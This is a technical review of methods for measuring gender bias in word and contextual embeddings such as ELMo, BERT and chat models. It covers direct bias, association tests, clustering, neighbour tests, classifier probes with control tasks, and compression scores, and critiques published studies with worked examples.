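Zhao and colleagues found two components in ELMo, one for gender from the context and one for the stereotype of the occupation, using differences between two vectors for the occupation. Basta and colleagues instead compared the two vectors for the swapped word itself.

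If stereotypes do have a direction of their own, the direct bias of 0.03 that Basta and colleagues measured could be low because they used the wrong direction. They excluded sentences with definitional words, so their profession vectors should contain little gender from the context. The gender that remains is associated with the occupation, and a direction learned from "she" and "he" may largely miss it.

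The evidence for a separate occupational direction is suggestive at best. Subtracting two vectors for "secretary" cancels whatever they have in common, including any fixed stereotype, so it is odd that the stereotype reappears as a component of the differences. Stereotyped occupations may respond differently to a change of pronoun. Zhao and colleagues' classifier was 14.5 percentage points more accurate for men than for women, but this result also rests on little data. Their test set had 62 sentences before they added gender-swapped copies, so the gap amounts to about nine sentences. A real gap would be unsurprising, since male pronouns are about three times as common as female ones in ELMo's training text, but its size is very uncertain.

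With two directions instead of one, the absolute cosine becomes the length of the vector's projection onto the plane they span, divided by the vector's length. The score expected by chance rises from 0.025 to about 0.039 in 1,024 dimensions, so two-direction and one-direction scores aren't directly comparable. The sign also loses its meaning, because a plane has no male end and female end.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, argue that one gender direction per layer is enough. They wrote a pair of texts that differed only in their gendered words, drawn from 11 pairs such as "queen" and "king", and ran principal component analysis on the differences in every layer. To check a direction, they found the cut-off that best separated male from female words by their projections onto it, then applied that cut-off to 595 male and 404 female words from another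 list. They call the resulting accuracy gender separability. The first component separated the words well in all layers. In the middle layers the second did about as well, but it resembled the first component of BERT's input layer, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that it adds hardly any information.

That conclusion may be right for their purpose of removing gender from BERT layer by layer, but it is less reassuring for measurement. The two components of a layer are at right angles by construction. If both separate male words from female ones, gender in that layer is split between them, and a score based on the first alone will miss part of it. Their check also uses words such as "actress" and "papa", which are gendered by definition. A direction could separate these words perfectly and still not capture a model's association of nurses with women.

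Klein and colleagues found that gender in their Dutch BERT model is spread over many of the 768 numbers in each vector. A classifier using only the most informative number was about 77% accurate, but removing that number from the full vector left accuracy above 92%. Gender could still lie along a single direction, because one direction can draw on all 768 numbers at once.

A researcher can compute direct bias with one, two and three components, along with the chance level for each. If the ratio of direct bias to chance is highest with one component, there is little reason to add more.

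### Gender directions in large language models

Recent work often learns the gender direction from whole prompts instead of pairs of words. In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) studied eight open chat models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences, asked it to name the gender each one indicated, and recorded the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. They used this score to sort the prompts into female, male and neutral groups. They then subtracted the average vector of the neutral prompts from the vectors of the other prompts, and averaged the female and male groups separately, giving more weight to prompts with a stronger answer. The gender direction is the difference between these two averages.

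Subtracting the neutral average, a form of centring, seems to help. On separate validation prompts, the correlation between a prompt's projection and the model's answer ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across the eight models, compared with 0.69 to 0.96 for the usual method, a plain difference between the female and male averages. This comes much closer to showing a link with behaviour than Basta and colleagues' evidence does, but the correlation doesn't measure stereotyping alone. Most of the original sentences stated the person's gender outright, and Cyberey and colleagues neutralised the wording in only half of the dataset, so part of the correlation must reflect a model's ability to recognise a stated gender.

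Cyberey and colleagues found that the zero point shifted when they changed datasets. They applied the direction learned for one model, Qwen-1.8B, to sentences with a missing pronoun. Projections still correlated with the model's choice of pronoun, at 0.82, but most sentences fell on the female side, including many for which the model preferred "he". They largely corrected this by subtracting the average vector of a third of the new sentences. An average absolute cosine would have hidden the problem, because it would have included the general shift in the measured bias.

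For their test of explicit gender cues, Klein and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary that best separates two labelled groups, on the vectors of gendered Dutch words. They used the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the gender direction. They then projected the professions in 5,148 short sentences such as "The woman is a plumber" onto this direction and counted how often the profession fell on the side matching the gender of the person mentioned. This happened in 82.5% of the sentences that matched the gender balance of the Dutch workforce and in 43.7% of those that went against it.

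The detailed results are more striking when arranged by profession. The table covers only professions without a feminine ending and shows how often their vectors fell on the male side.

| | Sentence about a man | Sentence about a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Male-dominated professions | 93% | 91% |
| Female-dominated professions | 40% | 40% |

The person in the sentence made almost no difference to which side of the gender direction the profession's vector fell on. Accuracy was 82.5% because the profession's usual side tended to match the person's gender, and it fell to 9% for women in male-dominated professions, where the two usually didn't match. When the profession had a feminine ending, however, the vector fell on the female side 83% of the time, even when the profession was male-dominated.

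One weakness in the method might exaggerate this. The classifier decides between male and female by adding a constant, the intercept, to the projection, but Klein and colleagues leave it out when they score professions, so their zero is not the boundary the classifier learned. A cue could also move every vector toward the female side without carrying many across zero, and counting the vectors on each side would miss that shift. A better measure would subtract a profession's projection in "The man is a plumber" from its projection in "The woman is a plumber", which cancels the zero point. The result would show how far the cue moves the vector, and could be compared with the distance between typical male and female professions.

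### Association tests as relatives of projection

Association tests compare sets of words without first computing a gender direction. The original is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which takes its design from a psychological test of how quickly people pair concepts. It uses two sets of target words, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. In the version that *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) uses, the targets are words about careers and families and the attributes are male and female names. The association of a single word w is

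s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

and the effect size for the whole test is

(average of s over X − average of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

When all vectors have length 1, the first formula, s(w, A, B), is the dot product of w with the average of A minus the average of B. If A and B contain female and male words, that difference gives a gender direction, and s(w, A, B) is the projection of w onto that direction multiplied by the length of the difference. Dividing by that length gives the signed cosine used to compute direct bias.

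The second formula, unlike direct bias, distinguishes embeddings A, B and C in the earlier table. If we treat their cosines as associations, with "nurse" and "librarian" as X and "plumber" and "engineer" as Y, the effect sizes are 1.74, −1.74 and 0.81, while direct bias is 0.16 for all three. If every cosine in embedding A were ten times smaller, its direct bias would fall to 0.016, but its effect size would still be 1.74. This is because effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, regardless of the distance between them. It is therefore fairly robust to the shrinkage that a shared component causes, but a "large" effect may rest on tiny differences.

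Testing a word in a contextual model requires putting it in a sentence. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts words into templates such as "This is a nurse" and compares the vectors for whole sentences. Tan and Celis's variant uses the vector of the word itself. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), which introduced SEAT, cautions that its results may not hold beyond the particular words and sentences tested.

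The Contextualized Embedding Association Test, or CEAT, uses natural sentences instead. It picks a random occurrence of each word, computes the effect size, and repeats this many times. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) took its occurrences from Reddit and ran 10,000 repetitions, the default in the published code. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

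CES = Σ v_i ES_i / Σ v_i

Here ES_i is the effect size of repetition i. Its weight v_i is 1 divided by the sum of the variance within that repetition and the variance between repetitions, so noisier repetitions get less weight. *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework* (2025) applied the test to ten lesson scripts for training tutors, treating effect sizes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 as small, medium and large.

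In *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, and they give two proofs for simple cases. The first concerns word frequency. In word2vec and GloVe, more frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose "door" is neutral, meaning that it has the same dot product with the vectors for "male" and "female". The cosine divides each dot product by the length of the attribute word's vector, so if one attribute word has a longer vector because it is more frequent, the cosines differ and "door" appears biased. They concede that paired gender words usually have similar frequencies. The pronouns in ELMo's training text differ in frequency, but the proof covers only static embeddings, and vector length grows slowly with frequency.

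The second proof concerns tests with one word in each target set. The numerator of the effect size is then the difference between the two words' associations, and the denominator, their standard deviation, is half the size of that difference. The effect size is therefore always 2 or −2 unless the associations are exactly equal. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman", and both results counted as highly significant. The example is fair but extreme, because normal tests use more words and reach 2 only if all the words in each set have the same association. Even in larger tests, though, effect size measures separation, so it can be high when the underlying differences are negligible.

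As a replacement, they propose the relational inner product association, which is the projection of a word's unscaled vector onto the gender direction. They extend the frequency objection to direct bias because it also relies on cosines. The replacement is less suitable for contextual embeddings because projections grow with the length of the vectors, so scores from different layers or models would not be comparable without further scaling.

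*Mind Your Bias* (2022) made a broader comparison, running SEAT, the word-level variant, CEAT and a test based on word probabilities on models including ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. Small choices changed the scores considerably. Templates tended to give larger effects, while sentences from Reddit gave more significant ones. SEAT found significant gender bias in Meta's open model OPT and almost none in BLOOM, another open model. Even SEAT and its word-level variant correlated inconsistently, although they differ only in which vector they use.

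Some of the conflict in earlier publications came from coding errors. The original SEAT code retrieved ELMo's character-based input vectors, which ignore the sentence, instead of its contextual ones, and Tan and Celis built on the same code. Once *Mind Your Bias* corrected such errors, results from different studies agreed much better. CEAT replicated almost exactly, which makes it the safest of the three for contextual embeddings. For gender, *Mind Your Bias* recommends using words such as "woman" rather than names such as "Kate", and the word's vector rather than the sentence's.

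## Running the clustering and neighbour tests

The clustering and neighbour tests use the distances between words, so unlike direct bias, they don't need a gender direction for the model under test.

### K-means on six words

Suppose six words each have a vector of two numbers. The first number reflects gender (positive for female), and the second reflects topic (positive for sport).

| Word | Label | Vector |
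|---|---|---|
| nurse | female | (4, −2) |
| nanny | female | (5, −2) |
| gymnast | female | (3, 2) |
| plumber | male | (−3, −2) |
| striker | male | (−4, 2) |
| goalkeeper | male | (−5, 2) |

K-means does not use the labels. It starts from two centres, often two words picked at random, and puts each word in the group of the nearer centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its group and reassigns the words, repeating both steps until no word changes group.

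Suppose the clustering starts with "nurse" and "gymnast" as its two centres. The squared distance from "plumber" is 49 to "nurse" and 52 to "gymnast", so "plumber" joins "nurse" and "nanny" in the first group, while "striker" and "goalkeeper" join "gymnast" in the second. This first split follows topic. The centres then move to (2, −2) for the first group and (−2, 2) for the second. The squared distance from "plumber" is now 25 to the first centre and 17 to the second, so "plumber" moves to the second group, and "gymnast" moves to the first. The groups now match the labels, and another round changes nothing.

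The starting words can affect the result. If the topic values were 3 and −3, the same start would end at the topic split, even though the gender split is tighter. The squared distances from words to their centres add up to 52 for the gender split and 76 for the topic split. It is therefore best to run k-means from many starts and keep the grouping with the smallest such total.

### Scoring groups that have no names

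K-means splits the words into two groups but doesn't label either as male or female. The researcher tries both ways of matching groups to labels and keeps the more accurate one. If one matching gets 30% of the words right, the other gets 70%, so the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

This choice raises the chance level slightly above 50%. Suppose a coin toss assigns each of n words to a group, and half the words carry each label. The number of correct words then has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. Keeping the better matching adds the average absolute deviation from the mean, so the expected accuracy is

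1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

This is 51.3% for 1,000 words, rising to 52.0% for the 409 that remain in PubMed, 54.0% for 100 and 58.9% for 20.

Imbalance can raise it further. If a share q of the words are female and k-means puts a share p of the words in one group, the expected accuracy is at least

1/2 + |2p − 1| × |2q − 1| / 2

In Basta's news corpus, 42% of the clustering words are female. If k-means put a tenth of the words in one group and the rest in the other, random labels would score about 56%. The excess over 50% disappears if either the labels or the groups are evenly split.

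A permutation baseline accounts for all this without a formula. The researcher keeps the groups that k-means found, shuffles the labels among the words, scores the result with the better of the two matchings, and repeats this about a thousand times. For 1,000 balanced words, about 95% of shuffles score below 53.1%. A score of 60% is well above that, so on a long list, beating the baseline shows little more than that the result isn't due to chance.

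To show how strong the match is, it helps to add a score that corrects for chance. The usual one is the adjusted Rand index. The plain Rand index (RI) is the share of word pairs on which the groups and the labels agree, either by putting both words together or by keeping them apart. The adjusted version is

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

A perfect match scores 1. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) explains that such corrections are meant to make two unrelated groupings score 0 on average. The index compares pairs, so nobody has to decide which group is male.

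The expected value depends on what counts as a random grouping. The standard choice keeps group sizes fixed, as shuffling the labels does, but *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives different corrections for other choices, so a study should state which it used. *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (2015) recommends the adjusted Rand index when the true groups are large and equal in size, as they are in most biased word lists. For unbalanced lists with small groups, it recommends adjusted mutual information, a similar score based on information theory.

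An accuracy of *a* corresponds to an adjusted Rand index of about (2*a* − 1)² when the list is long and balanced and the two groups are similar in size.

| Accuracy | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 70% | 0.16 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |

The 70.1% average accuracy that Basta and colleagues reported for ELMo in 2019 thus corresponds to an index of roughly 0.16. The index falls quickly because one misplaced word makes many pairs wrong, so this value does not mean that ELMo has 16% of the maximum possible gender bias. Accuracy is still worth reporting alongside the index because earlier studies report only accuracy.

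### What k-means picks up

K-means searches for the two groups with the smallest total squared distance to their centres, so it tends to split words along the largest differences among them. In the six-word example, suppose the topic values triple to 6 and −6. The gender values haven't changed, and the sign of the first number still separates the labels perfectly. But the total squared distance is now 76 for the topic split and 196 for the gender split, so k-means splits the words by topic. This gets four of the six words right, an accuracy of 67%.

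A low score is therefore weak evidence that gender is absent, especially for contextual embeddings, where a word's vector also varies with the sentence. Part of the gap between ELMo and word2vec, which scored 99.9%, may come from differences between sentences that are unrelated to gender. Averaging each word's vectors over, say, 20 sentences would reduce this variation and still give k-means one vector per word.

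Unlike direct bias, k-means is not affected by a component that all vectors share, because adding the same vector to every word vector leaves the distances between them unchanged. It is affected by differences in length, since a few very long vectors can pull a cluster centre towards them or form their own cluster. Centring the vectors and then scaling them to length 1 prevents this.

A high score shows that the main division in the list follows the labels, but that division may reflect something other than gender. Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, measured how strongly words in two static embeddings, GloVe and fastText, are associated with men or women. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 77% were more associated with men, compared with 55% of the top 100,000. The words most associated with men were typically verbs, such as "fight", at least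 in fastText, while those most associated with women were typically adjectives and adverbs, such as "emotionally". Engineering, sports and violence were among the topics associated with men, and appearance and kitchens among those associated with women. K-means could therefore match many gender labels by separating common words from rare ones, or verbs from adjectives.

The biggest worry with the standard list is probably that its male and female words differ in topic. Gonen and Goldberg print ten of the male words, and five could come from the sports pages: "rookie", "training camp", "journeyman", "teammates" and "knee surgery". The female words they print include "bra", "sew" and "diets". A model that could tell sport from clothing would sort many of these correctly even if it had learned nothing about gender. The association of sport with men is itself a stereotype, but the test would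 give the same score whether or not the model had made that association.

A researcher can check what the score reflects by labelling each word with its part of speech, frequency band and rough topic, then computing the adjusted Rand index between the groups and each set of labels. If topic matches the groups much better than gender does, k-means has probably grouped the words by topic. It also helps to repeat the test on a narrower list, such as sports nouns of similar frequency with equal numbers of male and female labels. A score that stays high on this list is much better evidence that the words cluster by gender.

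A further control replaces "he" and "she" with two ungendered words, such as "river" and "office". The researcher projects the same vocabulary onto the difference between their vectors and clusters the 500 words at each end. Words at opposite ends of any direction are likely to differ in many related ways, so this list may cluster well too. If it clusters as well as the gendered list, the gendered list's high score is not specific to gender.

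### Reading clusters off a plot

Papers often illustrate the clustering test with a coloured plot. Gonen and Goldberg used t-SNE and Basta and colleagues used UMAP, two methods designed to show high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together. Distances on such a plot can be badly misleading, so two well-separated patches of colour may be weaker evidence than they appear.

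Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could also have come from data whose clusters are barely separated. t-SNE identifies neighbours by turning the squared distance d² between two points into a weight, exp(−d²/2σ²), where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and dividing it by the sum of the weights. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels in the division. The plot therefore stays the same, even when the constant is so large that points are hardly closer to others in their own cluster than to points in other clusters.

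t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took high-dimensional data with two clusters, which t-SNE displayed correctly, and added a single point at the overall average. The two clusters disappeared from the plot. They also started from 200 points at equal distances from one another and changed the distances by about 1%, which produced completely different plots. They built these cases to make t-SNE fail, so they do not show how often ordinary plots are misleading. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, which is when t-SNE is least stable, and contextual vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

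The proofs do not cover UMAP, but Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reach a similar conclusion about both methods from earlier experiments. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not for judging how well two labelled classes separate, which is what readers do with a plot of male and female words. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue more generally that reducing hundreds of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data. K-means should run on the full vectors, and the plot should be only an illustration.

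### Why PubMed scores varied by 22 points

The best and worst top-layer clustering scores across Basta's ten sentence samples differed by 22 points for PubMed, 3 for the news, 2 for the TED talks and 1 for Europarl. Joining the three layers reduced the PubMed difference only to 17 points.

Basta suggests that PubMed's gap arises because the corpus is large and the words occur in varied contexts. Size can't be the main reason, because Europarl has almost seven times as many lines and the smallest gap. The shorter word list doesn't explain PubMed's gap either. PubMed's average accuracy was 79.4% over 409 words. If each word were independently right or wrong in each run, the standard deviation would be 2 points, and ten runs would typically span about 6 points.

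A gap of 22 points means that many words changed sides together. The most likely explanation is that PubMed's vectors have two good ways to split, one close to the gender labels and one not, and that changing the sentences can switch k-means from one to the other. For example, eight runs near 84% and two near 62% would give about the published average and gap. In that case, the average describes neither kind of run, and the fact that PubMed has the highest average of the four corpora means little.

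Comparing the runs can test this explanation. If k-means gives different groups for the same sentences, it needs more starts. If the groups change only with new sentences, the adjusted Rand index between runs will show whether the groupings fall into two types. Publishing all ten scores would also help, since readers can't tell from an average and a range whether one run was bad or five were.

### The neighbour test

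Clustering gives one score for a whole list, whereas the neighbour test scores each profession, then correlates those scores with the professions' original bias. In Gonen and Goldberg's version, a profession's score is the number of male-biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours in a vocabulary of 26,189 words.

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, write the score for a single word as

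(male-biased neighbours − female-biased neighbours) / k

where k is the number of neighbours, again 100. They trained 32 copies of each of several static embeddings from different random seeds and found that most words' scores were reasonably consistent across the copies. The scores also correlated with those from a cosine measure, at 0.897, and from a projection measure, at 0.836. By a stricter standard, which checks agreement separately for each word, the three measures mostly failed to agree. Du and colleagues point out that the neighbour score uses the cosine measure to label the neighbours, so some correlation between those two is built in.

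Geometry also contributes to the correlation. Two vectors that lie close together must have similar projections onto every direction, including those unrelated to gender, so a profession and its neighbours will also tend to have similar projections onto "river" minus "office". When the neighbours come from ELMo and the labels from word2vec, this is no longer guaranteed, but it remains likely as long as both models place related words together. The control with ungendered words is therefore just as useful here. It relabels every word by its projection onto the new direction and computes the correlation again. Only the amount by which the correlation for gender exceeds this baseline is evidence about gender.

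### Too many neighbours for the list

Basta and colleagues changed the test by looking for neighbours within the profession list instead of in a large vocabulary. In the four-corpus study, this list had at most 200 professions, but the test still used 100 neighbours. The correlation was exactly 1 for PubMed, which had 68 professions, and 0.971 for the news corpus, which had 114.

Each of the 68 professions has only 67 possible neighbours, so its neighbourhood contains every other profession. Basta's percentages imply 37 female and 31 male professions. Each female profession then has 31 male neighbours out of 67, and each male profession has 30, because it can't be its own neighbour. The share of male neighbours is therefore 46.3% for every female profession and 44.8% for every male one.

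If the original bias is recorded simply as male or female, the correlation is exactly 1 or −1, depending on which gender counts as positive. If it is recorded as a projection, the correlation is weaker but still depends only on the list and word2vec. ELMo's vectors make no difference in either case. This fits the published results, since the correlation was 1 in every run and for both choices of layer. (If the software counts each profession as its own neighbour, all the shares are equal and the correlation is undefined.)

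The news corpus has nearly the same problem. Each profession has 113 possible neighbours and the test uses 100 of them, so neighbourhoods can differ only in which 13 professions they leave out as the furthest away. There are 49 female professions, so the share of female neighbours for a female profession must lie between 35% and 48%, however biased the model is. A correlation doesn't reflect how small these differences are. Choosing the 100 neighbours at random also gives a correlation of about −0.25, rather than zero, between being female and having female neighbours, again because no word is its own neighbour.

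Basta recommends dropping the test when a corpus has few professions and applies this to PubMed. The same advice should apply to the news corpus. However, the number of professions does not fully explain the differences in correlation. Europarl and the TED talks contain 142 and 144 professions, so their neighbourhoods are about equally crowded, yet their top-layer correlations were 0.919 and 0.160. The other tests give these two corpora much closer scores, so bias probably does not account for the whole gap.

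A reasonable rule is to use at least 10 neighbours but no more than a tenth of the available words. With fewer than 10, one neighbour changes the share by more than 10 percentage points. With more than a tenth, the neighbourhoods overlap heavily and include words that are not especially close. In the news corpus, the rule allows 11 neighbours, which shrinks the built-in correlation from −0.25 to about −0.03. In PubMed, it allows only 6, so the profession list is too short for the test.

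Enlarging the pool is better than shrinking the neighbourhoods. If each profession's 100 neighbours came from the longer list of biased words used for classification, they would make up 4.5% of the pool in PubMed and 2.9% in the news. The PubMed score would then depend on the model's vectors, though it would still be uncertain by roughly 0.2 in either direction because PubMed has only 68 professions to correlate.

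## Running the classification test

K-means can miss gender when the words on a list differ more in topic than in gender. A classifier avoids this problem because it is trained on labels for some of the words and learns whatever separates the labeled groups. The classification test is therefore more sensitive than clustering, but a classifier can also score well for reasons unrelated to gender.

### Two classifiers

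Basta trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel on 1,000 words chosen at random from Gonen and Goldberg's list of 5,000 biased words, then tested it on the other 4,000. The score is the average accuracy over ten runs. Many of the words never occur in Basta's corpora, so the test sets must have been smaller, with between 1,223 and 2,923 words if the training set kept its full size. Even 1,223 words are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about two percentage points. As with clustering, the baseline is the share of the larger class. Averaging the accuracy on male words with the accuracy on female words returns the baseline to 50% and shows whether one gender is harder to predict.

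A radial kernel lets the support vector machine's boundary curve. The score of a new word with vector x is

f(x) = Σ a_i y_i exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²) + b

where the sum runs over the training words, x_i is a training word's vector, y_i is 1 for female and −1 for male, and training sets the weights a_i and the constant b. The number γ controls how quickly a training word's influence fades with distance. The prediction is in effect a weighted vote of nearby training words, which makes this version of the test a close relative of the neighbour test.

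Logistic regression is simpler. It estimates the probability that a word is female as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

and training chooses w and b to fit the labels. The boundary is flat and w is a direction, so a researcher can compare it with the gender direction used for direct bias.

The radial kernel's curved boundary can capture patterns that logistic regression's flat one misses, but it needs more data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, ran both classifiers on samples of 300 sentences in 72 settings, covering six models and four social attributes including gender. The radial kernel's AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was typically 0.068 lower, and it never beat logistic regression by more than 0.005. Both classifiers used default settings, so tuning might close part of the gap. Logistic regression still looks like the better default, with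 the radial kernel run alongside it for comparison with older studies. For both, the researcher should first rescale each dimension of the vectors to the same spread, using the training words only.

### Keeping the test words new

The test checks whether a classifier trained on the gender of some words can predict the gender of others, so no word should appear in both the training and test sets. If each word has only one vector, no word can be in both. But if a researcher collects several sentences per word and splits the sentences at random, "nanny" appears in both sets with the same label, and a classifier that recognises the word labels it correctly without having learned anything about gender.

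A repeated word distorts the result only if it helps predict the label. In a later experiment on translation models, Basta split sentences at random, so the same occupation could appear in both the training and test sets. But the labels recorded the gender of the person in the sentence, and equal numbers of sentences followed and reversed the stereotype, so memorizing occupations would have helped the classifier little.

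Near-duplicates are a milder version of the same problem. If "teammate" is in the training set and "teammates" in the test set, their vectors will be close, and so will the projections used to label them. Suppose 30% of the test words have near-duplicates in the training set, and the classifier gets 98% of these right but only 75% of the rest. The reported accuracy is then 82%, seven points higher than the accuracy on new words. Keeping each group of inflected forms and near-synonyms on one side of the split avoids this. A stricter version holds out a whole topic, for instance by training without sports words and testing only on them.

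Sentence templates should also be split carefully between the training and test sets. Hai and Li kept each combination of a template and a profession in only one of the two sets. When they dropped this precaution, the AUC rose by at most 0.011. The rise was small because every combination occurred equally often with male and female words, a balance that natural text may not have.

### Training on gendered words instead

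Researchers can also train the classifier on words that are gendered by meaning and test it on stereotyped ones. Hai and Li trained classifiers on sentences containing words from eight pairs, such as "man" and "woman" or "father" and "mother". They scored 160 sentences of the form "The person works as a nurse", covering 16 professions that are mostly male or mostly female in American labour statistics.

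AUC suits this design better than accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen female-labelled item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen male-labelled one. If three female items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and three male items score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the female item scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, it is not affected by a shift of the zero point between one kind of sentence and another, which caused problems for the projections of Klein and colleagues and of Cyberey and colleagues.

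A classifier trained on stereotyped words shows whether anything separates them, including topic, while one trained on gendered words shows whether "nurse" looks female in the same way that "mother" does. Topic is much less of a problem with gendered words, because nothing in the training data links sport with men. But training on gendered words can miss stereotypes that lie along a separate direction, as Zhao and colleagues suspected they do in ELMo. This version of the test is effectively direct bias with a learned direction and a signed score.

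The AUC in Hai and Li's experiment ranged from 0.688 to 0.873 across six models, and they report all six results as highly significant. Their p-values are consistent with treating the 160 sentences as independent, but the sentences cover only 16 professions, with ten sentences each, and sentences about the same profession probably get similar scores. If there were only 16 independent items, the AUC would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.15. On that basis, the highest result, for Qwen2.5-7B, is fairly convincing at 2.5 standard deviations above chance, but the lowest is unconvincing at 1.3.

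### What a classifier can learn from random labels

Hai and Li also trained classifiers directly on the 160 sentences. The AUC was 1.0 in every model, and they conclude that the models fully encode occupational stereotypes. The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the same 16 professions occurred in the training and test sets, in different templates, so the classifier only had to recognise 16 words. It would probably have done as well if the labels had been assigned to the professions at random.

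Classifiers can fit arbitrary labels because the vectors have so many dimensions. A flat boundary in d dimensions can separate almost any d + 1 points, however they are labelled. One ELMo layer has 1,024 dimensions, so logistic regression can fit 1,000 training words perfectly whatever their labels. Accuracy on training words is therefore not evidence of gender bias, and accuracy on test words is only as reliable as the split between training and test words.

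Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared a classifier's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task that used random labels. The real task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's vectors. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one of the same 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so a classifier could succeed only by memorising words. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

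| Classifier | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is no better than the linear classifier at the real task but memorises far more, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Stronger penalties on large weights and smaller training sets also raised selectivity, but dropout, the usual way to restrain such networks, mostly did not.

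Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, presents selectivity as the solution to overly powerful classifiers, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied it to part-of-speech tagging. There are two main objections to control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), the task is too unlike language, since the best model for it memorises the training words and guesses the most common tag for the rest. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the vectors came from an untrained network. The control score therefore depends on both the vectors and the classifier, so selectivity is an unreliable basis for comparing models.

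If the gender test's training and test sets share no words, a control classifier trained on random labels gains nothing from memorising words, so its score falls to chance. The control is still useful for checking the split, because a score clearly above chance means that some words appear in both sets. But it can't show whether a classifier that does generalise has learned gender or something else.

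The control labels have to preserve whatever the researcher suspects the classifier is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives an example. Its classifiers predicted from a language model's vectors whether the model would reach a correct answer, but they might only have been detecting how far along the text each vector came from. The control shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position, so position stayed exactly as informative as before. The real classifiers beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

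For gender, one would shuffle the labels within each topic. Suppose 85% of the sports words are male and 85% of the clothing words are female. A classifier that has learned only the topic scores about 85% on both the real and the shuffled labels. If the real score is 93%, the extra eight points come from something other than topic. The earlier control, which labels words by their projection onto "river" minus "office", is also useful because a classifier may generalise just as well to those labels.

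### Compression

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how hard the labels are to learn instead of the classifier's final accuracy. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the word vectors, but only the sender has the labels, which the sender must transmit in as few bits as possible. If gender is easy to read from the vectors, the receiver can predict most of the labels after a few examples, and the message will be short.

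The version that is easiest to run, called online coding, goes as follows. The sender transmits the labels of a small first block without any prediction, at one bit per label. Both sides train the same classifier on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one. They then train on everything sent so far, encode a larger block, and continue to the end. A label to which the classifier gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. That is 0.15 bits for a correct prediction made with 90% confidence, 1 bit for a coin toss and 3.3 bits for a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence. The total length is

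L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels of block i + 1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block and p_i is the classifier trained on the first i blocks. Compression is the length without any prediction divided by L, so for n words with two labels it is n / L. A useless classifier scores about 1.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with this score. In ELMo's input layer, the classifier was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But encoding the random tags took a message of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, because the classifier had to see far more examples before it could predict the random tags. Accuracy misranked the two tasks in eight of ten classifier designs for this layer, while message length ranked them correctly in all ten. Message length also varied less with the random starting point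 of training. Changing that starting point was enough to reverse the accuracy ranking of two ELMo layers.

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations* brought compression into research on gender bias. Studies should compare compression scores only for the same words and block sizes, because longer lists give the classifier more to learn from. The order of the words also affects the score, so it is best to average over several random orders and keep near-duplicates in the same block. Compression does not control for topic, because a rule such as "sports words are male" is easy to learn and shortens the message a great deal. The shuffled-within-topic labels are therefore as necessary for compression as for accuracy.

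### An untrained network

The third safeguard is to rerun the whole test on a network of the same design with random weights. Anything the classifier recovers from it cannot come from what the model learned in training. In Hewitt and Liang's study, a linear classifier identified parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained network (96.3%) as from ELMo's top layer (96.6%). Selectivity separated the two much better, at 20.6 and 31.4.

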